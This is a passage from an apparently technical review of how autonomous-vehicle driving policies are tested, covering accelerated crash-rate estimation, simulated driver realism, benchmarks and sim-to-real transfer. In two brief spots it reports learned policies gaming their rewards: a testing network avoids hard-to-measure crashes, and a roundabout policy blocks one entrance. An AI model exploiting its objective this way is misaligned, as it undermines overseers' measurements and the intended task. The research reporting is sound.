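0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.

The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, which is correct. An ordinary test would need about 5.6 million episodes to be as precise.

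In a longer episode, the other cars make many choices, and the weight is the product of one ratio for every choice:

W = [P(u₀|s₀) ÷ q(u₀|s₀)] × [P(u₁|s₁) ÷ q(u₁|s₁)] × …

Here P is the probability of manoeuvre u in situation s in natural traffic, and q is its probability in the test. The product can vary enormously. If the ratio at each of 100 steps is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the weights still average 1, but their variance is about 5 billion. With three such steps, the variance is less than 1. According to Liu and Feng (2022), this is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few other vehicles.

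### The curse of rarity

A neural network could learn which manoeuvres to make more frequent, but it would run into the variance problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described. Liu and Feng (2024) call the general form of this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that ordinary data contain very little information about these events.

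Suppose only one training sample in a million is safety-critical and the rest contribute nothing on average to the update. Liu and Feng prove that an update based on all the samples then has at least a million times the variance of one that counts only the critical samples. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary samples produce updates of similar size, an assumption they consider plausible early in training.

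Three proposed remedies can work together. Developers can collect or generate more examples of rare events, build models that generalise better from few examples, or prevent dangerous situations through methods such as formal safety rules and roadside sensors.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the idea of using only critical data and applied it to testing. They used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic, while the driving software under test stayed fixed.

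The method keeps only the time steps at which another car's action could change the chance of a crash. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second, and discards steps where this is negligible. It then joins the remaining steps, so that the reward at the end of an episode passes directly from one critical moment to the previous one. For example, if one car cuts in and another swerves 2.8 seconds later, the two events become neighbouring steps in the training data, although 28 uneventful steps separated them.

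To see whether this helped, the researchers first trained a network only to cause crashes. On 400 metres of three-lane highway, it controlled the eight cars nearest to the car under test and earned 20 points for a crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. Ordinary PPO, trained on all the data, made no progress, but the network trained on only the critical steps learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars boxed in the car under test.

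Measuring a crash rate is harder than causing crashes, because the importance weights must stay manageable. The network therefore controls only the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a particular hostile manoeuvre. Otherwise, that car and all the others follow models fitted to recordings of drivers in Michigan, so most of the ratios in each weight equal 1. The researchers also had to replace SUMO's default drivers, which almost never crash.

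During training, the network loses points for a crash in proportion to the crash's weight. A large weight means that the test makes the crash too rare compared with real traffic, so a single occurrence can distort the estimate. The researchers found that a network trained only on traffic it generates itself can escape the penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to measure, and the test then underestimates the crash rate. They prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that always gave the hostile manoeuvre a 1% probability.

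### The speed-up and its checks

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The simulations covered highways and a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
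| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Physical car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Physical car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

These ratios count only test episodes and leave out the computing used to train the traffic, which took 500 processor cores. That computing matters less if the trained traffic can test many cars. On the highway, the same traffic, without retraining, also gave an accurate crash rate for a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

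In the main check, on the 400-metre, two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary episodes and 3.15 million accelerated ones. The raw crash rate was about 1 in 6 million in ordinary traffic and 1 in 310 in accelerated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests. The types of crash, the speed difference at impact and the distribution of near misses also agreed.

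This is good evidence that the weighting works, but it is less precise than one might expect from the number of episodes. At the reported rate, 234 million ordinary episodes contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate error in the frequency of one type of crash. Both the ordinary and accelerated tests are also simulations, so if their models of natural driving are wrong, they will produce the same wrong result.

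For the physical tests, a Lincoln sedan drove on two tracks in Michigan, a highway track with ramps and an urban track with roundabouts. It ran Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. SUMO generated virtual cars around the Lincoln, and a radio link sent their positions to the sedan. The sedan could react with its real brakes and steering without danger of hitting another vehicle.

The largest speed-ups come from these tracks, but the evidence for them is weaker. Nobody could drive 25 million laps to check the result. The full driver models would have required about 10,000 laps, which was still too many, so the researchers used simpler models based on the IDM with some random variation. The Lincoln also received the other cars' positions directly instead of detecting them, so the crash rates exclude perception errors.

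### TeraSim

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into *TeraSim*, an open-source testing platform built on SUMO. It adds hazards such as hostile drivers, careless pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones to ordinary traffic. Each moving hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car travelling at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. The developers adjust the probabilities to match real crash statistics, and dense reinforcement learning makes the hazards more frequent during a test.

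One of the crashes found in Autoware involved two hazards in succession. A car cut in sharply, and the Autoware car braked to a complete stop. A test that ended there would have recorded a success, but the Autoware car then pulled away so slowly that a driver behind failed to react and hit it.

Sun and colleagues also estimated Autoware's crash rate from about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours on several 36-core cloud computers. They gave the planning software perfect information about its surroundings. The car still crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, which they estimated was about 2,000 times the average human driver's rate.

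The comparison is somewhat unfair to Autoware, because the human figure matches the rate of reported crashes and people don't report every crash. With Kalra and Paddock's higher estimate, which includes unreported crashes, the ratio falls to about 1,100. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error. At Autoware's estimated crash rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving should produce about 40 crashes, so they could have checked the weighted estimate fairly easily.

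### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the frequency of dangerous behaviour in the test, but the correction requires knowing its frequency on the road. In the roundabout example, suppose one driver in 2,000 accelerates, rather than the assumed one in 10,000. The true crash rate is then 10 in 100,000, five times the estimate, and the error would not show up in the test results.

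Frequencies this low are hard to measure. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings often contain only typical driving. They therefore estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a theory of how drivers make imperfect decisions. Their estimate depends on an assumption about people in place of the missing data, and that assumption may be wrong.

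Matching the total number of crashes, as TeraSim does, helps only partly, because a simulation could have the right total but too many rear-end collisions and too few dangerous merges. Crash statistics also mostly describe people driving among other people. A car that stops unexpectedly, as Autoware did, may provoke behaviour from other drivers that is rarer around human-driven cars.

Any event that the simulation leaves out has a probability of zero in it, and weighting the results cannot correct for the omission. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly modelled other vehicles and road layouts, and that a complete test would also cover conditions such as weather. A lost load on a motorway would therefore add nothing to their estimate, however many episodes they ran.

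Defenders can reply that an ordinary collision count depends on the same kind of assumptions. A merge test among standard IDM cars also relies on an unstated frequency of reckless driving, usually zero. With importance sampling, researchers can change an assumed frequency and recalculate the crash rate from the same episodes. In the roundabout example, the rate would rise from 2 to 10 in 100,000 as the assumed share of dangerous drivers rose from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing a single figure, though it still wouldn't cover events that nobody modelled.

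### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so counting them takes fewer episodes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the lowest time-to-collision in each simulation as its main example of a safety measure, and estimates how often that time falls below a threshold in normal traffic. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a continuous risk score to guide training.

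Near misses may not turn into crashes at the same rate for every policy. Suppose policy A's time-to-collision falls below one second in 1 of every 1,000 merges, and 1% of these near misses end in a crash. Policy B has half as many near misses, but 10% of them end in a crash. Counting near misses would make policy B look twice as safe as policy A, even though it crashes five times as often.

Time-to-collision can also miss danger. A car following 2 metres behind another at the same speed has no finite time-to-collision because the gap isn't closing, but it will probably crash if the car ahead brakes hard.

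Liu and Feng give a better reason to record near misses, which is that a policy needs to train on both near misses and crashes to learn which actions succeed and which fail in the same kind of situation. For measurement, it is safest to use near misses only after checking how often such situations end in crashes for the same policy in the same simulator. Accelerated testing makes this check practical because it produces plenty of near misses and crashes.

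### Whether measurement has to come first

Many of the policies in this literature don't need such sensitive tests yet. A policy that crashes in 2% of episodes has less than a 1% chance of completing 300 without a collision, so a short ordinary test is enough to reject it. Testing also has to start over whenever a team retrains the policy, so a team that ran 3 million episodes after every change would waste most of them.

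That is a good argument for leaving the precise estimate until late in development, but not for delaying accelerated testing. A developer can find a failure such as Autoware's slow recovery after a cut-in without accurate frequencies, as long as the simulated behaviour is possible. The developer can then fix the fault without knowing whether it would cause one crash in 10,000 trips or one in a million. Accurate frequencies become essential when the developer claims that the remaining risk is small enough for a public road.

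## Whether simulated drivers behave like people

A crash rate from a simulator also depends on how the simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle. Suppose a pushy policy enters 1,000 gaps that are safe only if the circulating driver brakes. If every simulated driver brakes, the test records no crashes, but if 2% of real drivers wouldn't brake, the same entries would cause 20 crashes on the road. Tests with IDM drivers tend to underestimate crashes in this way because those drivers brake instantly for a car that cuts in. In replayed recordings, drivers never make room for the ego vehicle, so a policy that edges forward and enters only once somebody has slowed down waits until time runs out. Researchers may then discard a policy that would have worked well on the road.

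How realistic simulated drivers need to be depends on the purpose of the test. Designers of safety layers need real drivers to stay within the assumed limits, such as a maximum speed, but don't need to know how common each behaviour is. Training in varied traffic works if human behaviour falls within the simulated range, or close enough to it for the policy to cope. Researchers who study faulty rewards need little realism, only that merging slows the other cars somewhat. Those who measure rare collisions need the most, because their simulated drivers must react as people do, and with the same frequencies, even just before a crash.

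### How much the choice of drivers matters

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested the same driving software among several kinds of simulated driver. The tests used 1,000 highly interactive scenes, including merges and unprotected turns, from Waymo's public recordings. A scene scores zero if the software's car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane-keeping.

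They tested three kinds of software. PDM is a rule-based planner that picks the best of 15 possible paths but can't change lanes. The PPO policy learned by self-play with a simple reward, and SMART learned by imitating recorded drivers.

| Software under test | IDM traffic | Copies of the PPO policy | Aggressive drivers | Cautious drivers | Replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 24.0 | 29.1 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
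| PPO policy | 46.7 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 21.5 | 37.7 |

PDM scored twice as high among aggressive drivers as among cautious ones, probably because hesitant cars blocked its path. The PPO policy beat SMART by 19 points in IDM traffic but by only 1 point among replayed drivers. A researcher who used only IDM traffic would therefore have been much more confident in self-play's advantage than one who used only recordings. Neither comparison shows which policy would do better among people, since the replayed drivers couldn't react.

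The PPO policy almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. In IDM traffic its collision rate was about ten times as high, and training for 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues think GIGAFLOW's method of giving each driver a different reward narrows this gap, though it takes much more computation.

### Recordings of real roundabouts

Researchers can check simulated drivers against recordings of real ones. Three public datasets, rounD, openDD and INTERACTION, contain roundabout traffic recorded largely by drones, which can film every vehicle at once without drivers noticing. Software turns the video into a track for each road user, which gives its type and, many times a second, its position, speed and heading.

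The rounD dataset has about six hours of traffic from three roundabouts around Aachen, Germany, with more than 13,000 road users. The openDD dataset has about 62 hours and nearly 85,000 tracks from seven roundabouts. INTERACTION covers roundabouts, merges and intersections, recorded in several countries.

These tracks show what drivers did but not what they intended. In *ROSA*, Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026) used recordings of one openDD roundabout to train a model that predicts where road users will go. They inferred each driver's intended exit from where the car left. When the model was given the intended exit in advance, its average error five seconds ahead fell from 3.0 to 2.4 metres. A real car could have this information only if other drivers shared their routes.

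The datasets contain almost no crashes because crashes are rare even at dangerous roundabouts. One of the worst in Michigan has about 1.2 crashes for every 10,000 km driven on it. If each openDD track covered 100 metres, the whole dataset would total about 8,500 km and, at the Michigan rate, contain about one crash. By the same calculation, rounD would have about a one in six chance of containing any. The recordings can show whether simulated drivers choose realistic speeds and gaps, but they provide very little information about how often or how people crash.

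### A simulator fitted to real crashes

NeuralNDE is a simulator whose drivers are supposed to crash as often as real ones. It is based on that Michigan roundabout, a busy two-lane one in Ann Arbor. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) used data from roadside sensors that tracked every vehicle 2.5 times a second, along with police reports and videos of crashes.

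A neural network receives the positions and headings of up to 32 vehicles over the past two seconds and predicts a range of likely positions for each over the next two. The simulator samples a movement for each vehicle from these predictions, applies it, and repeats this every 0.4 seconds.

Training rewards the driving network for giving recorded movements a high probability. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish simulated tracks from real ones, and the driving network learns to produce tracks that the discriminator misclassifies as real. This is meant to stop small errors from building up until the simulated cars drift off the road.

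Without further correction, the simulated drivers crash far too often, because the recordings contain too few close calls to learn from. NeuralNDE therefore checks each step for cars that are about to hit each other. With a certain probability it lets the crash happen, and otherwise another network pushes the cars apart. The researchers adjusted this probability by running the simulation repeatedly and applying the rule

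new probability = old probability × (real crash rate ÷ simulated crash rate).

For example, if letting 1% of these crashes happen produced four times the real crash rate, the next run would let 0.25% happen. They then set a separate probability for each type of crash, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes, to match the real mix.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The researchers tuned the simulator to match both the real crash rate and the mix of crash types, so neither match is a successful prediction. The severity of the crashes is better evidence, since no setting controlled it directly. The researchers estimated injuries from the change in speed at impact, and the results were similar to those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

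In ordinary driving, the simulated cars' speeds and distances from each other also closely followed the recorded distributions. To check yielding, the researchers measured the distance and speed of the nearest circulating car when a car slowed below 5 mph at an entry. NeuralNDE matched real traffic on these measures much better than SUMO did. It also matched the distribution of post-encroachment times, which indicates that its near misses were about as close as real ones.

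The crash comparison covers only one roundabout, the same one that supplied the training data. The researchers built another version of NeuralNDE from rounD, but used it to check only normal driving. They also joined a simulated roundabout to an intersection to show that the method could cover a road network, but there they compared its traffic with traffic from another simulator, SUMO. Simulating an hour of traffic took about 24 minutes, so training a policy in NeuralNDE would be slow.

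A bigger problem arises when an automated car joins the traffic. NeuralNDE's probability of letting a crash happen comes from conflicts between human drivers. If the car's policy cuts in more often than people do, or leaves others less time to react when it does, the right probability could be quite different. The network that pushes cars apart could then prevent crashes in the simulator that would happen on the road. Yan, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated cars and that the simulator may need further development to account for this.

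### People among simulated cars in Milan

Another approach puts a real person among the simulated drivers. Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, modelled a four-arm mini-roundabout in Milan using SUMO. They measured traffic and queues on each arm over six consecutive ten-minute periods, then tuned seven settings of the simulated drivers until the average and longest queues were close to the real ones.

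A simulation can produce realistic queues even if its drivers don't yield realistically, because drivers who accept short gaps but pull away slowly could produce much the same queue as drivers who wait for longer gaps and accelerate hard. The tuned drivers had a reaction time of about half a second, quick enough to avoid some crashes that people would have. After tuning the model, the researchers removed the pedestrian crossings and used correction factors to represent their effect.

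They then used PPO to train automated cars to cross quickly and pollute less. In a simulated hour with 1,540 vehicles, the average crossing time fell from 17.9 seconds with no automated cars to 15.3 seconds when every car was automated. Human-driven cars benefited too, taking 16.4 seconds when 90% of the traffic was automated. The paper gives no collision rate.

Ten people then drove through the roundabout in a Politecnico di Milano simulator with a moving cockpit and a wraparound screen. They were 22 to 33 years old and had never used a driving simulator. Each drove both with 20% of the other cars automated and with 80% automated, then compared the two.

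| Question | Preferred 80% automated | Preferred 20% automated | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which felt safer? | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Which was smoother? | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Which did you prefer overall? | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The answer on safety could be due to chance, since if ten people chose at random, at least eight would give the same answer about 11% of the time. An earlier test in the same laboratory did not find the preference. Previati, Mastinu and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic simulation with human in the loop*, used a three-arm roundabout with 40 vehicles and didn't tell drivers how many were automated. Of 12 answers about safety, six reported no difference and the other six were evenly split. On smoothness, six favoured the more automated traffic, four favoured the less automated traffic and two noticed no difference.

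*Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility in a Roundabout* (2023) reports the same answers as Ferrarotti and colleagues, evidently from the same ten people, so it doesn't add a third test. It also reports that the first policy for the automated cars cornered with a sideways acceleration of more than 1 g, roughly the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The researchers retrained the policy with limits on acceleration and jerk, which kept the sideways acceleration below 0.5 g but made the cars slower. Passengers in the driving simulator then rated the comfort as satisfactory.

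All these results concern how the traffic felt to the participants. They don't show whether the participants drove like the simulated drivers around them. To help find out, researchers could use the same equipment to record which gaps each person accepted and how hard they braked, then compare this with what an IDM driver does in the same position. Ten young drivers are too few to represent a city, but they might be enough to reveal a large error in the model.

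### The Sim Agents benchmark

The best-known public comparison of simulated drivers is a benchmark that Waymo launched in 2023. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software uses those versions to estimate how probable the real events were. For example, if a real driver was travelling at 8 m/s, a model scores well when its simulated speeds cluster around 8 m/s and badly when they cluster around 12 m/s.

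The software repeats this for other features of the motion, for interactions such as collisions and distances between vehicles, and for how well vehicles keep to the road. The overall score is a weighted average of the results. Distelzweig and colleagues applied the 2024 version to their 1,000 interactive scenes.

| Simulated drivers | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Keeping to the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
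| Recorded drivers, repeated exactly | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| PPO policy trained by self-play | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random actions | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

An exact copy of the real drivers scores only 0.80, because the scoring pools all the moments in a scene instead of comparing them one by one. The IDM scores about two-thirds of the way from random actions to real driving, and SMART about 85%. The IDM is weakest at matching how cars speed up, slow down and turn.

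SUMO does slightly worse than the IDM in that table. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) converted Waymo's scenes into SUMO road networks and randomly varied the drivers' settings. SUMO scored 0.653 on the full 2024 benchmark. The highest score in the comparison was 0.751, from an 8-million-parameter version of SMART.

Liang also ran the simulators for 60 seconds instead of eight, which gives errors time to build up. SMART had a lower collision rate than SUMO (0.35% against 0.47%), but its cars left the road nearly three times as often. Another learned model, TrafficBots, had a collision rate of 25%. In one SMART scene, drivers turning left failed to yield to oncoming traffic and caused several crashes. A simulator that scores well over eight seconds can evidently still have serious failures of the kind that matter at a merge.

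Newer models score higher. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) lists SMART-R1, a successor to SMART, at 0.786. That score uses the 2025 rules, which also check whether cars run red lights, so it isn't directly comparable with older scores. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboard.

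Further gains in the score may not mean much. Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road make up half the score. The recordings also contain false collisions, caused by errors in the positions or sizes of vehicles. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the tracks Cornelisse checked included a collision and 16.3% went off the road. Almost all of the collisions were probably errors. A model can therefore gain points by reproducing mistakes in the data.

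To show the effect, Cornelisse took the real drivers' tracks and changed only the records of collisions and leaving the road, to show that neither ever happened. The edited tracks scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The scoring also treats ten collisions in one simulated version of a scene the same as one.

In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, pure self-play scored 0.68 on the benchmark, and self-play with a little human data scored about 0.725. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, even though it crashed more often. The benchmark captured the gain in human-likeness from adding human data to self-play, but a higher score didn't mean safer driving.

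The score's main weakness for roundabouts and merges is that it doesn't directly measure how drivers respond when another driver wants room. Cornelisse argues for measuring gap acceptance, yielding and negotiation, and for treating safety separately from how closely simulated drivers resemble people.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept simulation as evidence but expect the manufacturer to show that the simulator is credible. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a credibility assessment that covers what the simulator can do, how accurate and correct it is, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the purpose. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving use much the same framework.

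Comparing a simulated car with a physical one on a test track can show that the simulator reproduces braking and steering accurately. It is little evidence of whether other drivers will make room for a merging car, because the drivers on a track usually know they are in a test. A manufacturer that wants to use simulated merges as evidence of safety should also have to show that its simulated drivers yield as often as people do at the same gaps and speeds.

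### A test that could settle the question

Drivers may treat automated cars differently from cars driven by people, so matching recordings of people driving among people would not be enough. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite a field test in which 18 people accepted smaller gaps around a recognisable automated car and merged closer in front of it after overtaking. They also cite a driving-simulator experiment in which the gaps that 95 people chose depended on the automated car's driving style and on whether they could recognise it as automated. A traffic simulation that left out these effects would underestimate how often people cut in.

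A more convincing test would be to predict drivers' reactions to an automated car before it arrives. Researchers would record traffic at a roundabout where no automated cars drive and fit several human-driver models to it, including a simple one such as the IDM. They would then add the automated car's actual software to each simulation and publish the predictions, including the share of drivers who make room at each size of gap, how hard they brake, and how often they pull out in front of the automated car. After publication, the car would drive there with a safety driver, and the researchers would compare its encounters with the predictions.

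This test wouldn't take much driving. If about 70% of drivers make room at a certain gap, 320 encounters are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points. The test would be far too short to compare crash rates, since 320 trips of 100 metres cover only 32 km. But a model whose simulated drivers reacted very differently from people would fail it, and researchers would have good reason to distrust the model's crash rate as well. Hiding the car's sensors on some trips would show how much drivers' reactions depend on recognizing that the car is self-driving, and repeating the test months later would show whether local drivers had learned to exploit its caution.

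Waymo could run a version of this test with little new equipment. Its benchmark already requires entrants to model other road users separately from Waymo's own car, so that the model could in principle work with new driving software. Researchers could freeze such a model before Waymo released an update that made its cars merge more assertively, then score the model's predictions against recordings from the first few weeks after the release.

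## Whether trained policies work in physical vehicles

A policy trained among perfectly realistic simulated drivers could still fail in a physical car if the simulator's sensors, delays and vehicle response are not roughly accurate. Several teams have moved policies from a simulator to a vehicle without retraining them (zero-shot transfer). It is unclear how much we can learn about merging from those tests, since most of them left out either real drivers or the decision to merge.

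### How small errors add up

Take the earlier roundabout entry, where the ego vehicle needs 3.9 seconds to clear the conflict point and a circulating car 40 metres away takes 5.0 seconds to reach it. That leaves a margin of 1.1 seconds. In a physical car, several things can eat into it (the sizes here are invented):

- Sensing error: the other car is 2 metres closer than the sensors report, so it arrives 0.25 seconds early.
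- Delay: the ego vehicle starts moving 0.3 seconds after the measurement.
- Vehicle response: the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, and needs 4.3 seconds to clear.
- Other drivers: the circulating driver speeds up at 0.5 m/s² and arrives 0.6 seconds early.

The entry is safe with any one of these errors. The first three together leave a margin of about 0.1 seconds. With all four, the vehicles crash because the other car arrives after 4.2 seconds and the ego vehicle needs 4.6 seconds to get clear.

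Vehicle response alone depends on several factors. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a policy to follow another car smoothly and considers differences in mass, air resistance, engine output, engine inertia and tyre grip. A policy trained only in an empty car on a dry road may misjudge how quickly a full one accelerates in the rain.

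### Model cars at a roundabout

The best-documented early tests used model cars. Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, trained policies in SUMO through Flow and moved them to a 1:25 scale model town at the University of Delaware. Seven cars approached a single-lane roundabout, four from the west and three from the north. The policy set the acceleration of the first car in each group. The other five followed the IDM, and a separate rule held cars at the northern entrance while a car on the roundabout was close enough to hit them.

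The reward favoured high speeds, but at first it left out cars that had not yet entered the simulated area. The policy therefore learned to block one entrance and let traffic from the other go very fast, a loophole much like the one at Pan and colleagues' ramp. The researchers closed it by penalising stopped and crawling cars.

They then trained one policy on accurate information and another with random errors in both its observations and its accelerations. The errors in the learned cars' positions had a standard deviation of 44 metres at the simulator's scale, which made the policy cautious. In simulation, the two policies received almost the same reward. Both learned to slow the western group so that the northern group could go first.

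The two policies behaved very differently on the model cars. The policy trained with noise consistently slowed the western group. Compared with a run in which every car followed the IDM, it cut the average travel time from 15.7 seconds to 14.8 and the longest from 24.0 to 18.7. The policy trained without noise left the average unchanged. It often mistimed the groups, and some runs ended in collisions and pile-ups, though Jang and colleagues don't say how many. They call the test relatively limited because each policy had only three runs, against a single baseline run, and the cars started from the same line-up every time.

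Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, ran a larger experiment in the same model town. This time they varied the number of cars in each group and when each group set off. As well as random noise, they tried an adversary that was rewarded for lowering the policy's reward. The adversary could alter the policy's observations, its acceleration commands, or both.

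| Training | Runs | Average travel time | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all cars follow the IDM) | 47 | 23.6 s | 0 |
| No noise | 32 | 22.8 s | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 18 | 23.0 s | 0 |
| Random noise in actions | 37 | 23.1 s | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 26 | 25.8 s | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations | 26 | 21.4 s | 10 |
| Adversary alters actions | 23 | 22.1 s | 0 |
| Adversary alters both | 29 | 22.1 s | 0 |

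All the crashes happened with the fastest policy, which accelerated especially hard. Its two learned cars hit each other. A team that judged transfer by travel time alone would have picked this policy. The other policies' crash-free records are some evidence of safety, but weak, since 29 runs without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of almost 10%.

These results also weaken the earlier conclusion that transfer depends on noise. This time the policy trained without noise had no crashes in 32 runs and saved more time than any of the policies trained with random noise. Any of several changes could explain why it did better than its 2018 counterpart. Chalaki and colleagues used PPO instead of TRPO, penalised jerky driving and speeding, varied the size of the groups during training, and allowed braking at 3 m/s² instead of 1.

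The two experiments tested whether a policy could handle real friction, delays and motors, and showed that some policies could not. Neither tested the policies among unfamiliar drivers, because the other model cars followed the IDM, as the simulated ones had during training. Sensing was also nearly perfect. Cameras around the model town located each car to within a millimetre, and a central computer sent the policy the positions of all the relevant cars.

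### A full-size car in Parma

A group at VisLab, a company that grew out of the University of Parma, later tried roundabout entries in city traffic. Its first learned policy, described earlier, crashed much more often on an unfamiliar roundabout. Capasso and colleagues had also tested that policy on real video of traffic and reported that its choices matched those of ten people well.

The match was a poor guide to how the policy would drive in a real car. Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi (2020), in *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the policy in a self-driving car and found it unusable, because errors from the car's sensors and positioning system made the policy repeatedly reverse its decision about whether to enter.

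They therefore trained new policies on simulated copies of several Parma roundabouts. In some training runs they added noise that shifted and resized the other cars, sometimes hid one, and distorted the ego vehicle's path and the shape of the entry lane. In others they held one roundabout back from training and used it to choose the best version of the network. The table shows each policy's average crash rate over 9,000 episodes on a further roundabout not used in training.

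| Training | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| One roundabout (the first policy) | 9.3% |
| Five roundabouts | 10.9% |
| Five roundabouts, with noise | 2.1% |
| Four roundabouts, with a fifth to choose the best version | 4.8% |
| The same, with noise | 0.9% |

Adding roundabouts to the training didn't help by itself, although the group had earlier concluded that a wider range was needed. Adding noise helped, as did choosing the version of the policy that performed best on an unfamiliar layout. Part of the improvement came from waiting longer to enter, as the safest policy took about a third more time steps than the first one to complete the same number of entries.

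The safest policy then made more than 100 entries "without errors" onto a real roundabout in Parma, from three approaches and in ordinary city traffic. The network only classified the way as clear, not clear, or uncertain enough to creep forward, and the car accelerated or braked accordingly.

This is far better evidence about merging than anything from the model town, because the sensors and the drivers were real and the network decided when to enter. But the test was small. A policy that crashed in 0.9% of entries would have about a 40% chance of completing 100 entries without a crash, and one that crashed in 3% would have about a 5% chance. The real roundabout was also one of the four the policy had trained on. Capasso and colleagues don't define an error or describe how busy the traffic was. They also don't say whether a safety driver or another system could override the network, or how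 often either did so.

For the group's next road test, Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to set both steering and acceleration ten times a second. They trained it on empty streets to follow a route and respect speed limits of 4 to 8.3 m/s, then had it drive a car around a quiet neighbourhood of Parma.

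In a simulator, a steering command can take effect at once, but a real steering system takes time to respond. Researchers trained two policies in simulation, each with a different way of imitating the real car's response. For the first, a simple filter smoothed the policy's commands to imitate the lag. For the second, the researchers recorded how their car responded to a human driver's pedals and steering wheel, and trained a small network to reproduce that response. Both policies reached their destination in every simulated trip. On the road, the first steered erratically, and a human sometimes had to stop the car from leaving the road. The second never needed a human to do this.

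A human still took over when other road users got in the way. Maramotti and colleagues reasonably didn't count these takeovers as failures, because the policy had never trained with traffic, but the test therefore didn't measure how well the policy negotiates with other road users. They also had only one car, so they couldn't check whether the network that imitated its steering would suit another model of car.

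Waymo's commercial driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads, which shows that a system trained partly in simulation can work in traffic. But Waymo hasn't published failure rates for the same merging policy in simulation and on the road, and a researcher with a SUMO result would need that comparison.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest public experiment with learned control took place near Nashville in November 2022. It aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which heavy traffic brakes and restarts for no visible reason. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) describes how a consortium called CIRCLES trained more than 150 drivers, then put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 for five days. The team tried several controllers, some learned and others designed by hand.

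*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) explains the learned policy. It worked through the car's adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car in front. A central server suggested target speeds based on traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes. The policy controlled the car's speed using these suggestions and the car's own recent motion and cruise settings. The driver steered, and so also had to join the motorway and change lanes.

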